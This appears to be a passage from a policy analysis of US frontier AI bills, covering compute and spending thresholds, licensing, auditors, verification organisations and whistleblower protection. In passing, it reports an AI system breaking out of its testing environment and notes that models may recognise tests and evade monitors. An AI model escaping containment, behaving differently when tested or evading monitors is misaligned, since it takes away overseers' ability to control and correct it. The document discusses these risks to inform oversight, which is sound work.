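The same clause creates a difficulty for models whose weights are public. If one company releases a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a startup makes a small adjustment to it, the combined total is above 10^26, and the startup could arguably have become a frontier developer. The clause could be read more narrowly, to count earlier training only when the same company did it, but then a well-funded company could take a rival's public model and improve it greatly without being covered. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a sensible compromise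 by generally treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The startup's adjustment would use far less than that.

The hardest gap to close is the compute used when someone runs the model. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make a hundred attempts at a problem and keep the best. If the model with 200 billion active parameters writes a million tokens of reasoning, it uses about 4 × 10^17 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of its training compute. Yet that reasoning may let it complete a difficult cyberattack that it would otherwise fail. Since counting training compute more carefully won't help, evaluators would have to test models with plenty of compute and test them again when better tools appear. The FRONTIER Act partly provides for this, because a new feature can count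 as a "substantial modification" that requires a fresh report, but only if the model was already above the threshold.

Cloud companies could help with enforcement because they can see when a customer rents enough chips for a very large training run, even if the customer never reports it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers. Its successor, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, as CSIS notes.

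### Regulating companies instead of models

Under all these repairs, the law still regulates individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggest regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, and that a company's total spending on AI research and development could determine whether the law covers it.

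A test based on a company's AI spending is appealing largely because companies are more stable than models. Developers change their training methods every few months, and each change opens another argument about what counts as compute. A company that spends billions on AI meets the spending test whether the money goes to pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation. The test also exempts a startup that fine-tunes a public model.

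Many of the dangers also come from how a company works. Poor security can let a thief copy a model's weights, and a careless experiment can cause harm before the company has anything to release. Representative Erin Houchin made a similar point when the FRONTIER Act was introduced. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, she cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a month later Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was seeking new language on containing models after the incident, which involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Rules on containment apply most naturally to the company that runs the tests, whichever model it is testing.

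The FRONTIER Act is only partly built around companies. It assigns the heavier duties by company size, but most of those duties concern "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a very large developer trains one model above this threshold for internal use and sells a cheaper one below it, the cheaper model needs no transparency report, even if millions of people use it. This would probably happen often, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold. A law built fully around companies could apply the safety framework to every model a covered developer trains.

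A spending threshold can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best while the most advanced AI is very expensive, and efficiency gains weaken a spending threshold just as they weaken a compute threshold. If a given ability becomes eight times cheaper in two years, developers that spend far less than $1 billion will eventually reach it. Spending is also easier to rearrange than compute. A developer could leave the data centre on a partner's books or pay for chips with shares, and an auditor would have to decide how much of a building used for both training models and serving customers counts as AI development.

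Still, a company threshold looks like the better basis for duties such as audits, security and internal monitoring, which make sense only for an organisation. It needs a second trigger to cover small developers with unusually capable models.

### Using capability as the trigger

The most direct second trigger is the dangerous ability itself. If a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, it hardly matters how many operations were used to train it or how much its developer earns. A capability trigger also captures gains from better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning, provided that the testers use the model well.

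Using a capability threshold to decide which developers are covered is somewhat circular, though, because a coverage rule is meant to decide whom the law can require to test, and nobody knows that a model has crossed the threshold until someone tests it. If every developer had to prove that its model was not dangerous, even a two-person startup would need access to a virology laboratory. Covering only developers that had already found a danger would give them a reason not to look for one.

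The usual solution is to use the tests in sequence. Compute or spending determines who has to run evaluations, and the results determine what else the developer must do. The regulator also needs the power to cover developers that the first test misses, based on evidence such as evaluation scores that match those of models already covered. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold.

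Companies dislike such powers because they cannot be certain in advance whether the law applies to them, and an official could use the powers to harass a developer that is out of favour. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both problems. Some uncertainty would remain, but without such powers any developer could avoid the law by staying under a known threshold, however capable its model.

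### Who can change a threshold, and how quickly

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years. Any increase requires public notice and comment and takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published.

This conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, because more companies can afford to cross it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because dangerous abilities then need less compute. The Under Secretary must weigh both but can only raise the threshold.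 If a review found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the Under Secretary could only ask Congress for a new law.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which also uses 10^26, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. A joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature, so this is little faster than passing an ordinary law. The European Commission can itself raise or lower the EU's 10^25 threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

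The American caution is defensible, because the threshold determines how many companies an agency controls, and legislators have reason to worry about an agency that can expand its own authority. Investors also want to know whether a startup will face regulation before they fund it. But at the rate Epoch AI estimated, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a legislature that needs a year to update a fixed threshold will always be behind. Congress could set a range in the statute, for example from 10^25 to 10^27, and let the regulator move the threshold within it after a short consultation. Moving the threshold outside that range would still require a vote.

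## How a licence or approval would work

After deciding which developers a law covers, legislators must decide whether those developers need permission to train a model, to use it internally, to release it, or for all three. They must also settle what an applicant submits, who decides and by what standard, how long the decision may take, what conditions a licence carries, how a developer can appeal, and how a regulator can withdraw a licence.

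### A full licensing procedure

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains the most detailed design, which adapts the procedure US aviation officials use to certify new types of aircraft. The design includes a Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy. A developer would enter the process by reporting plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The agency could also bring a somewhat smaller model into the process if it had an unusual design.

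The developer then applies for authorisation to train. The application describes the model's architecture, its training data and where the developer plans to deploy it, and sets out a training timetable, safety measures and data-centre security. The developer also predicts how well the model will perform at a series of checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), with a margin of error for each. These forecasts determine how much security the developer has to pay for, so overestimating performance is expensive. Underestimating it can stop the project, because the agency can order a pause if a model matches the best in the world only a third of the way through training and looks likely to improve a great deal more.

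A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts decides whether the project may pass each gate. While the model trains, the agency draws up a "certification basis", a list of requirements for deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. Doing this work during training shortens the wait afterwards. The developer then runs the experiments, and agency staff, who have full access to the model, repeat a sample of them, ideally without revealing in advance which ones. Some requirements are too abstract for a single experiment, so the developer combines several results into a written argument.

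If the board is satisfied, it issues a certificate listing the permitted uses, and any other deployment is illegal. Conditions can include outside monitoring, human oversight and a shutdown procedure. A developer whose model fails a requirement can either change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it more narrowly. Most would probably try the narrower deployment first. The certificate does not expire, but the agency and the developer keep testing the model as new tools appear. The agency can impose fines or suspend or revoke the certificate.

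General American administrative law would supply much of the appeals process. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer could ask a court to overturn an arbitrary refusal. Before revoking a licence, an agency normally has to give written notice and a chance to comply, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Judges would rarely overrule the agency on virology, so a developer's best hope would usually be to show that the agency had ignored evidence or broken its own rules. Speed is a bigger problem, because a court case can easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier. A licensing law would therefore need a specialist panel that could hear appeals within weeks.

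Legislators also have to decide what happens when the agency misses a deadline. If the application is then approved automatically, Congress can weaken the law by underfunding the agency, whereas under automatic refusal, underfunding stops new models. A reasonable compromise would allow the agency one extension, with written reasons, after which the developer could ask a court to order a decision.

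### Gates before training, internal use and release

Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, whether or not the developer ever releases the model, so only approval before training comes before the risk of theft. This is the main reason *Certified Safe* requires authorisation so early. Early authorisation also lets the regulator require a secure test environment before the first test. But officials have only forecasts to judge before training, and capabilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. The regulator would block harmless models if its criteria were too strict, and would check little besides security if they were lenient.

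Requiring approval before internal use would cover what a company does with a finished model before selling it. Engineers might use the model to write security software or help design its successor, and a flaw in the model could then spread into everything it worked on. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged Senate leaders to require more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

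Engineers have to run a model to test it, which makes it hard to separate testing from use. A statute could define internal use by what the model can access. Until the developer had approval, it could run the model only in a closed environment, cut off from the internet and the company's live systems. Even then, a model could break out of the closed environment during testing, before any decision on approval. Secret internal use is also hard to detect, because from outside it looks like ordinary research.

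Release is much easier to police, since a company can't sell a model to the public in secret. Evaluators can also test the finished product with its safeguards, so this is the best point to catch misuse by customers. A check at release misses theft and accidents inside the company, and evaluators can't anticipate every tool that users will later attach to the model.

According to *Certified Safe*, a first licensing regime might require approval only before release, then add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. That order made more sense in 2024. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026, so adding approval before internal use now looks more urgent than adding approval before training.

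### Licensing data centres as well as models

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes licences for computing facilities as well as developers. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and would have to submit plans for managing risks and shutting the system down. A cloud company or data centre would need a separate licence if it ran more than 10^17 operations per second, and would have to track its hardware and verify its customers' identities.

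A site running at 10^17 operations per second would take just over three years to reach 10^25 operations. A developer would need about twelve such sites to finish in 100 days. The low threshold therefore makes it difficult to hide a large training run by spreading it over many small facilities.

A threshold of 10^17 operations per second would also cover many facilities that are of little concern. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 250 chips would reach the threshold, and many universities have that many. Even the secure testing cluster that the Federation of American Scientists memo proposes for the government would need a licence at its upper size of 512 chips. A threshold of 10^18 would still cover any single site that could reach 10^25 operations within about four months.

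ControlAI's third licence is for applications. A company that built a product on a licensed model would declare its purpose and sector, and approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed and did not significantly increase the model's capabilities. This would help the regulator notice when someone turned an approved model into something more dangerous. But it would require paperwork from thousands of firms that have never trained a model, and it is the hardest of the three licences to justify.

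### Approval in the congressional bills

The office in Mitt Romney's 2024 bill would have reviewed models for a fixed list of dangers, including biological and cyber risks. A fixed list gives officials specific things to test for and makes their decisions easier to defend in court. But this list left out loss of human control. The office would have had to report unforeseen dangers to Congress, but that would have been a slow substitute for reviewing models for loss of control.

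The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is closer to a compulsory research programme than to a licence. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up its testing programme, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's stated purpose, according to the text on Congress.wiki, is to give Congress the data and experience it needs to oversee AI. This is a sensible start if nobody yet knows what the pass mark should be, but it leaves open what happens to a model that does badly.

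Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and the government would rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, giving them a reason to be careful even after passing the government's tests.

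Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the current bills, but their main complaint is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of efficiency improvement, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of almost five in that time.

### The SAFE AI Act's power over pace

SAFE would also let CAISI control how quickly developers advance. CAISI could require them to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as compute. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

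A limit on capability growth needs a way to measure it, and the units of existing indexes have no natural meaning. The limit could also protect whichever company is already ahead. If CAISI let every developer gain 10 points a year on some index, a company 20 points behind the leader could never catch up while the leader used its full allowance. A ceiling that applied to all developers and rose each year would avoid this, and would limit the most advanced models, which matter most.

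Inputs are easier to check, but limiting them becomes less effective as methods improve. If CAISI let developers triple their training compute each year while better methods made each operation about 2.8 times as productive, effective compute would grow more than eightfold a year. CAISI would have to tighten the limit regularly, and would need to see the developers' research to know by how much.

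Requiring human oversight may prove the most useful part of the power, if CAISI defines oversight by what people do. An engineer who approves 500 AI-written changes in an afternoon is technically overseeing the work, but has little time to review each change. CAISI could require a person to choose the research goals, understand each major experiment before it starts, and have enough time to reject it.

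### One model under three designs

In the example of the model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations and 69 days of training, the developer wants engineers to use it for AI research as soon as training ends and plans to release it four months later. On day 23 of training, the model turns out to be far more capable than anyone expected. After training, testers run the novice trial described earlier and get the same result. The model appears to raise novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, but the true figure could be anything from roughly 0 to 20.

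| Stage | *Certified Safe* | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer needs authorisation, based on its forecasts | Release approval does not yet apply | No training licence, but CAISI may have limited capability growth or compute |
| Day 23 | Developer revises its forecasts; board can pause training | Release approval does not yet apply | Developer may have to slow down if a growth limit applies |
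| Internal use, from day 69 | Developer needs a certificate that covers internal use | Engineers can start without release approval | Government evaluators test the model first |
| Public release | Board decides whether the model meets every requirement | Government approves or refuses, relying on independent assessors | Model must meet federal standards; Secretary can block it |

The main difference is in the four months before release. If the developer needed approval only for release, its engineers would spend that time using the model to build its successor, so a refusal would stop sales but not undo the research. *Certified Safe* and SAFE would both make the engineers wait before using the model this way. But if the developer trained the model in the first year after SAFE became law, most of SAFE's requirements would not yet apply, and the government would have to rely on the bill's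 emergency power.

Under all three designs, someone eventually has to interpret the trial. Suppose the law treats an increase of more than 10 points as unacceptable. The trial data could not prove that the increase was above or below that limit, so the model would be kept off the market if the developer had the burden of proof and allowed on it if the regulator did.

With 400 novices in each group instead of 100, and the same success rates, the range would narrow to about 5 to 15 points, which still would not settle the question.

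### What a developer can prove

Sexton argues for compulsory vetting to determine whether models are safe to release. Strictly speaking, no series of tests can determine that. Suppose evaluators give a model *n* independent chances to cause some harm and it never does. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. After 300 attempts without harm, the true rate could still be 1%. Evaluators would need about three million such attempts to show that the rate was below one in a million, and users of a popular model could exceed that number within an hour. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is doubtful once models can recognise a test.

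A law that required developers to prove their models safe would therefore amount to a ban, unless officials quietly lowered the standard. If the regulator had to prove danger before refusing a licence, licensing would add little to an ordinary power to stop dangerous products. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of justifying an emergency order on the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That is reasonable for an exceptional order against a company that is otherwise free to operate, but a licence is meant to make the applicant produce the evidence.

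The regulator can instead have the developer prove narrower claims, such as that the model gives novices little help with a particular attack, or that its safeguards withstand a month of expert attempts to defeat them. *Certified Safe* asks for requirements that experiments can demonstrate, that are as specific as possible, and that together cover every important danger. The last two aims conflict, because a more specific list is more likely to omit something and give "an illusion of safety assurance". *Certified Safe* therefore suggests starting with broader principles and adding precise rules as the regulator gains experience.

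Loss of control is the hardest case because no test can settle how a model would behave if it could escape supervision. The developer could instead show that it would notice and stop a misbehaving model, for example by demonstrating that the model cannot reach its own weights, that independent monitors check its actions and that the shutdown procedure works. Inspectors can verify all of this without knowing the model's goals. This argument will weaken as models become better at evading monitors, so a licence based on it should expire within a few months, or sooner if a more capable model arrives.

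The developer should carry the burden of proof for these claims, because it has the model, the data and the money. The regulator should publish its requirements in advance and explain any refusal. If neither side can resolve a serious danger, the fairest default is probably a limited deployment, with few users and little autonomy, that the developer can expand as evidence accumulates. That default does not suit a model whose weights the developer wants to publish, because nobody can recall weights after publication.

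### Weighing benefits against an absolute limit

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan's office published, defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the simplest version, with *B* for the value of the benefits, *p* for the probability of a catastrophe and *H* for its cost, a model passes if

B > p × H

A model that would bring $20 billion in benefits passes if its probability of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe is below 0.2%.

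This approach has the advantage of counting the good a model does, which a regulator afraid of blame might otherwise ignore. But it works badly when many models pass. If 20 models a year each carried an independent 0.2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4% a year and 33% over a decade. Someone who trusted the $10 trillion figure might accept even that risk, but it is much harder to accept if the catastrophe could kill millions of people, most of whom had no say in the decision and got little of the $20 billion.

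The estimate of benefits would also come mainly from the developer, which has an incentive to be optimistic. A regulator should at least count only the benefits that existing models don't already provide. A new model that is slightly better at writing code has a large market but may add little to public welfare.

An absolute limit rules out a model whatever its benefits. ControlAI proposes several, including bans on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and on AI that improves or develops other AI systems. Officials could not waive these limits for expected revenue, and the limits would apply even to models below the compute thresholds. But "general tasks" is too vague to test. The ban on AI improving AI is clearer, but leading developers already use AI in this way, so the ban would immediately force them to change how they work. ControlAI might welcome that, but a legislature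 should understand this effect before voting for the ban.

The best standard would probably combine the two. A statute could set a few absolute limits, such as a ban on releasing a model that can substantially help a novice cause a pandemic if evaluators can reliably defeat its safeguards. The regulator would weigh benefits and risks only for models within those limits, and would track the total risk from all the models it had approved.

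### The case against licensing

The most obvious drawback is delay. If each review took three months and developers released a new model every six, the public would spend half of every cycle waiting for a finished product. Some of that waiting would be dangerous, since a hospital could use a better model to find and fix holes in its software before criminals exploited them. Planning the tests during training, as *Certified Safe* recommends, would recover some of the time, and the regulator could give defenders early access. Delay would still be a drawback, though, and the regulator would have little reason to reduce it if it never reported how long its reviews took.

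Licensing can also entrench the largest companies, which already employ lawyers and evaluators and can spread the cost over more customers. For developers above 10^26 operations, though, the added cost would be small. A $5 million licence application would add less than 4% to the earlier estimate of $140 million for compute. Inexperience would be a greater disadvantage for newcomers. Under *Certified Safe*, the board would consider an applicant's record when deciding how closely to supervise it, so a newcomer's first application could take longer than one from an established developer. Published test methods and help with compliance costs would reduce these disadvantages. The objection is much stronger against ControlAI's licence for applications, which would cover companies far too small to employ a compliance department.

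Political favouritism is a more serious danger. An official who can delay a product worth billions has power over its maker, and a president could use that power to punish a critic or reward a donor. Technical complexity makes such abuse easier to hide, because officials can always request another test. Supporters of licensing can reply that the government already influenced the release of GPT-5.6 without a licensing statute, and that written criteria, deadlines and appeals would leave officials less room for favouritism than private requests do. Their argument about procedure is convincing, but a statute would also make the power permanent and extend it to companies that might have refused a request. Legislators who distrust the current or next president therefore have good reason to care who appoints the board.

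Open models would be hard to license under any procedure, because once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot monitor use, patch the safeguards or obey an order to withdraw the model. Users can also retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse. A fair test would therefore have to treat an open model as though it had no safeguards, so the model might fail where an identical closed one passed. Refusing a licence in such cases would hurt researchers who need to examine models and startups that cannot afford to train their own. It would also do nothing about weights that a foreign developer had already published. Still, open release cannot be undone, which justifies a stricter standard for the few models with very dangerous abilities. For all other models, the regulator should have to approve open release on the same terms as closed release.

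### Compulsory evaluation without a veto

OpenAI, which called for licensing in 2023, now proposes a weaker system. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes eventually requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

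This would avoid several problems with licensing. A slow or vindictive agency could not hold up a model indefinitely, and developers could use other evaluators alongside CAISI, which OpenAI prefers to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Publication would also put some pressure on companies, since few would want to explain to a jury why they had ignored a government warning about a harm that later occurred.

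But the proposal is weakest in the most important case, when evaluators find a serious danger and a developer in a close race decides to release anyway. A developer could also use up the time before the deadline by handing over information slowly, so the countdown should pause whenever CAISI is waiting for the developer. The requirement applies only to public release, and OpenAI would leave highly capable internal deployments to periodic assessments by outside organisations.

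OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint depends on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to build. Pre-emption could take effect immediately, so these state laws might lose force long before a federal system was working. Congress could prevent this by delaying pre-emption until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations.

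Compulsory evaluation would be a good first stage, because a licensing authority would need the same staff, methods and access. It does not fit easily with Altman and Brockman's later proposal that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new limit on capability. If a developer and the evaluators disagreed about whether the safeguards were adequate, someone would need the power to refuse permission, and the June blueprint does not give anyone that power.

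## Inspection, audits and incident reports

A regulator can use its power to refuse permission only if it knows what the developer is doing. In the licensing example, engineers use a new model for four months to build its successor before anyone outside the company can try it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, points out in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the bill would not make developers disclose anything before training or internal use. The government therefore could not be confident that it knew what they had built until they released it.

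### Evaluators, verifiers and auditors

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, also calls for on-site examiners and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. The FRONTIER Act would use private organisations instead. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year, and very large ones would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

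| | Government evaluators (SAFE AI Act) | Licensed IVO (FRONTIER Act) | Annual auditor (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this model safe enough to use or release? | Are the company's precautions adequate? | Did the company follow its own safety framework? |
| Access | On site | Unredacted records, staff and systems on request | Similar, but the company can forbid copying and note-taking |
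| Skill | Depends on government pay | Must show technical qualifications to get a licence | Needs experience with frontier safety experts, but no licence |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, unless Congress sets a fee | The company | The company |
| Independence | Strong from the company, weaker from politicians | Company chooses the IVO; government can revoke its licence | Company chooses the auditor; neither may have a financial interest in the other |

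Evaluators who work on site can notice things that nobody wrote down, such as a team quietly skipping a test before a deadline. Sexton notes that government staff can also use classified intelligence about attackers more easily than a private company can. But an evaluator who shares an office with engineers for years may come to see problems as they do, so the government should rotate its evaluators. It would also have to compete to hire them, which is why the FAS memo recommends special hiring powers and competitive pay.

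The cost of placing evaluators in frontier labs is manageable because there are so few labs. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. Twenty evaluators in each lab, at $500,000 a year per person including overheads, would cost $50 million a year. That is more than three times CAISI's current budget of $15 million but half of the $100 million a year that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

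Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea of IVOs, argues for private verifiers in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that funding CAISI to run the tests would not be enough because the necessary tests don't exist yet. The best independent work comes from small groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Guaranteed demand would draw money and talent into the field.

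This is a good argument for having several private testers, but not for letting companies choose them. Relying on private testers would also leave a gap in assessments while the testing industry grows. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the assessments first and gradually hand them over to private testers if a healthy market develops. That order seems right, since the models that most need checking already exist.

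Under the July bill, the annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its safety framework, and the IVO judges whether the framework is any good. A company too small to need an IVO could therefore follow a mediocre framework and pass every audit, although the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. In the June draft, the IVO judged both compliance and the quality of the framework. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post about that draft, compares its design to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law under which managers set their company's financial controls and an outside auditor checks them.

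### How an IVO would work

An organisation applying for a licence would give the Under Secretary a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. Under the July text on LegiScan, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. Almost no organisation could meet a strict reading of that standard today, so the Under Secretary would probably have to license very few or interpret "adequate" generously.

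The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or lets its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put its concerns in writing. Lawsuits are a weaker threat, because victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Oversight of IVOs therefore depends heavily on the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions.

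A developer would choose its own licensed IVO, and would have a year to do so after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days allowed for writing the rules, the requirement would start about 18 months after the bill became law.

The IVO could then ask for any unredacted records, staff interviews or access to systems that it reasonably needed. The company could impose narrow security rules, but the IVO would have to disclose any serious limit on its access. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would publish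 a redacted version. The IVO would also have to report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

These requirements cover internal use as well as release. The July bill defines an assessment as a review of the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. It does not clearly require the IVO to test the model itself, though the Under Secretary could add that requirement by regulation. Hadfield's description of verification as a "crash test" of the product, which referred to the June draft, therefore does not quite fit the July bill. Sexton notes that the bill also does not require anyone to decide before a release whether the model should be blocked.

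If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who then considers an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, which may be long after it first becomes suspicious. Suppose the model in the licensing example finishes training on day 69 and the IVO sees an alarming result on day 75. If the IVO then spends three weeks repeating the test, the deadline falls on day 99, after the engineers have used the model for a month. With results as uncertain as those of the novice trial, a careful IVO might never reach a firm conclusion. Congress could fix this by requiring IVOs to tell the Under Secretary about a serious suspicion at once and send the conclusion later.

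### When the inspected company pays

If three IVOs shared six clients equally, and each earned half its income from each of its two clients, a harsh report could cost an IVO half its business. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose their funding and follow conflict-of-interest rules, and would forbid companies to make an annual auditor's fee depend on the results. But a company could still punish a harsh report if it can hire a more lenient auditor the next year. It is also hard to see how an IVO can be independent of the AI industry when all its income comes from it.

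Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), argues that competition will improve their methods and that the government can revoke the licence of any IVO whose work proves inadequate. But IVOs would compete for the approval of the companies they verify. Because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier might do well for many years before anyone discovered how little it had checked.

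AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter conditions. Evaluators should have full editorial control, do no other significant business with frontier companies and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Each company should also admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. These conditions would help, and the disagreements would be especially useful to a regulator, but a company could still choose and pay its evaluators.

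The FRONTIER Act's own remedy is a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO would count the licensed IVOs, examine their capacity and independence from the industry, and recommend changes. The report could alert Congress if the industry had captured the IVO market, but the GAO could not replace an IVO or cancel a contract. The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, probably months before any developer had to hire an IVO.

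Letting the regulator assign the IVO would be more effective. The Under Secretary could draw one at random from those qualified for the work, for a single three-year term, and the developer could object only to a specific conflict of interest or security problem. The IVO would then not need to please the developer to keep a contract. Assignment would bring its own political fights, because evaluators' independence from groups outside the industry is also in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. A random draw would at least make it harder for an administration to choose evaluators it favors.

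Developers could also pay into a common fund. If six developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could spend $60 million on assessments, and no IVO would have to bill the company it inspected. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select. Pooling the fees does little if a company can still choose its evaluator, so Congress should adopt both pooled fees and assigned evaluators. Together they would cost developers little more than they pay now.

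### The OpenAI dismissals

By September 2026 frontier companies were calling for outside evaluators to work inside them, and the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed these calls in a letter. On 9 October, three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's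 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has good reasons to control information that could help someone steal a model or attack its systems. But an evaluator also relies on employees to mention awkward results that nobody thought to put in the official file, and they will say less if they believe they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly. An evaluator can therefore lose access to such information even if it keeps its logins and office space.

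The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO a legal right to interview staff on request, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a company that refused. But the July text does not protect an employee who answers candidly or volunteers something the IVO didn't know to ask about. A better law would set up a secure channel through which any employee could send safety information to the assigned evaluator, and would override company confidentiality rules for anything sent that way. The company could require employees to use this channel but could not punish them for using it. Both sides would then know in advance how employees were allowed to share safety information.

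### Protecting whistleblowers

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have banned retaliation against whistleblowers at frontier companies, but the July FRONTIER Act has no such ban. State protections might survive, because the bill's pre-emption clause covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting and does not mention retaliation. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September cited whistleblowers' accounts as a reason to act. Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners left whistleblower protection out of their minimum requirements, which looks like a mistake after the events of October.

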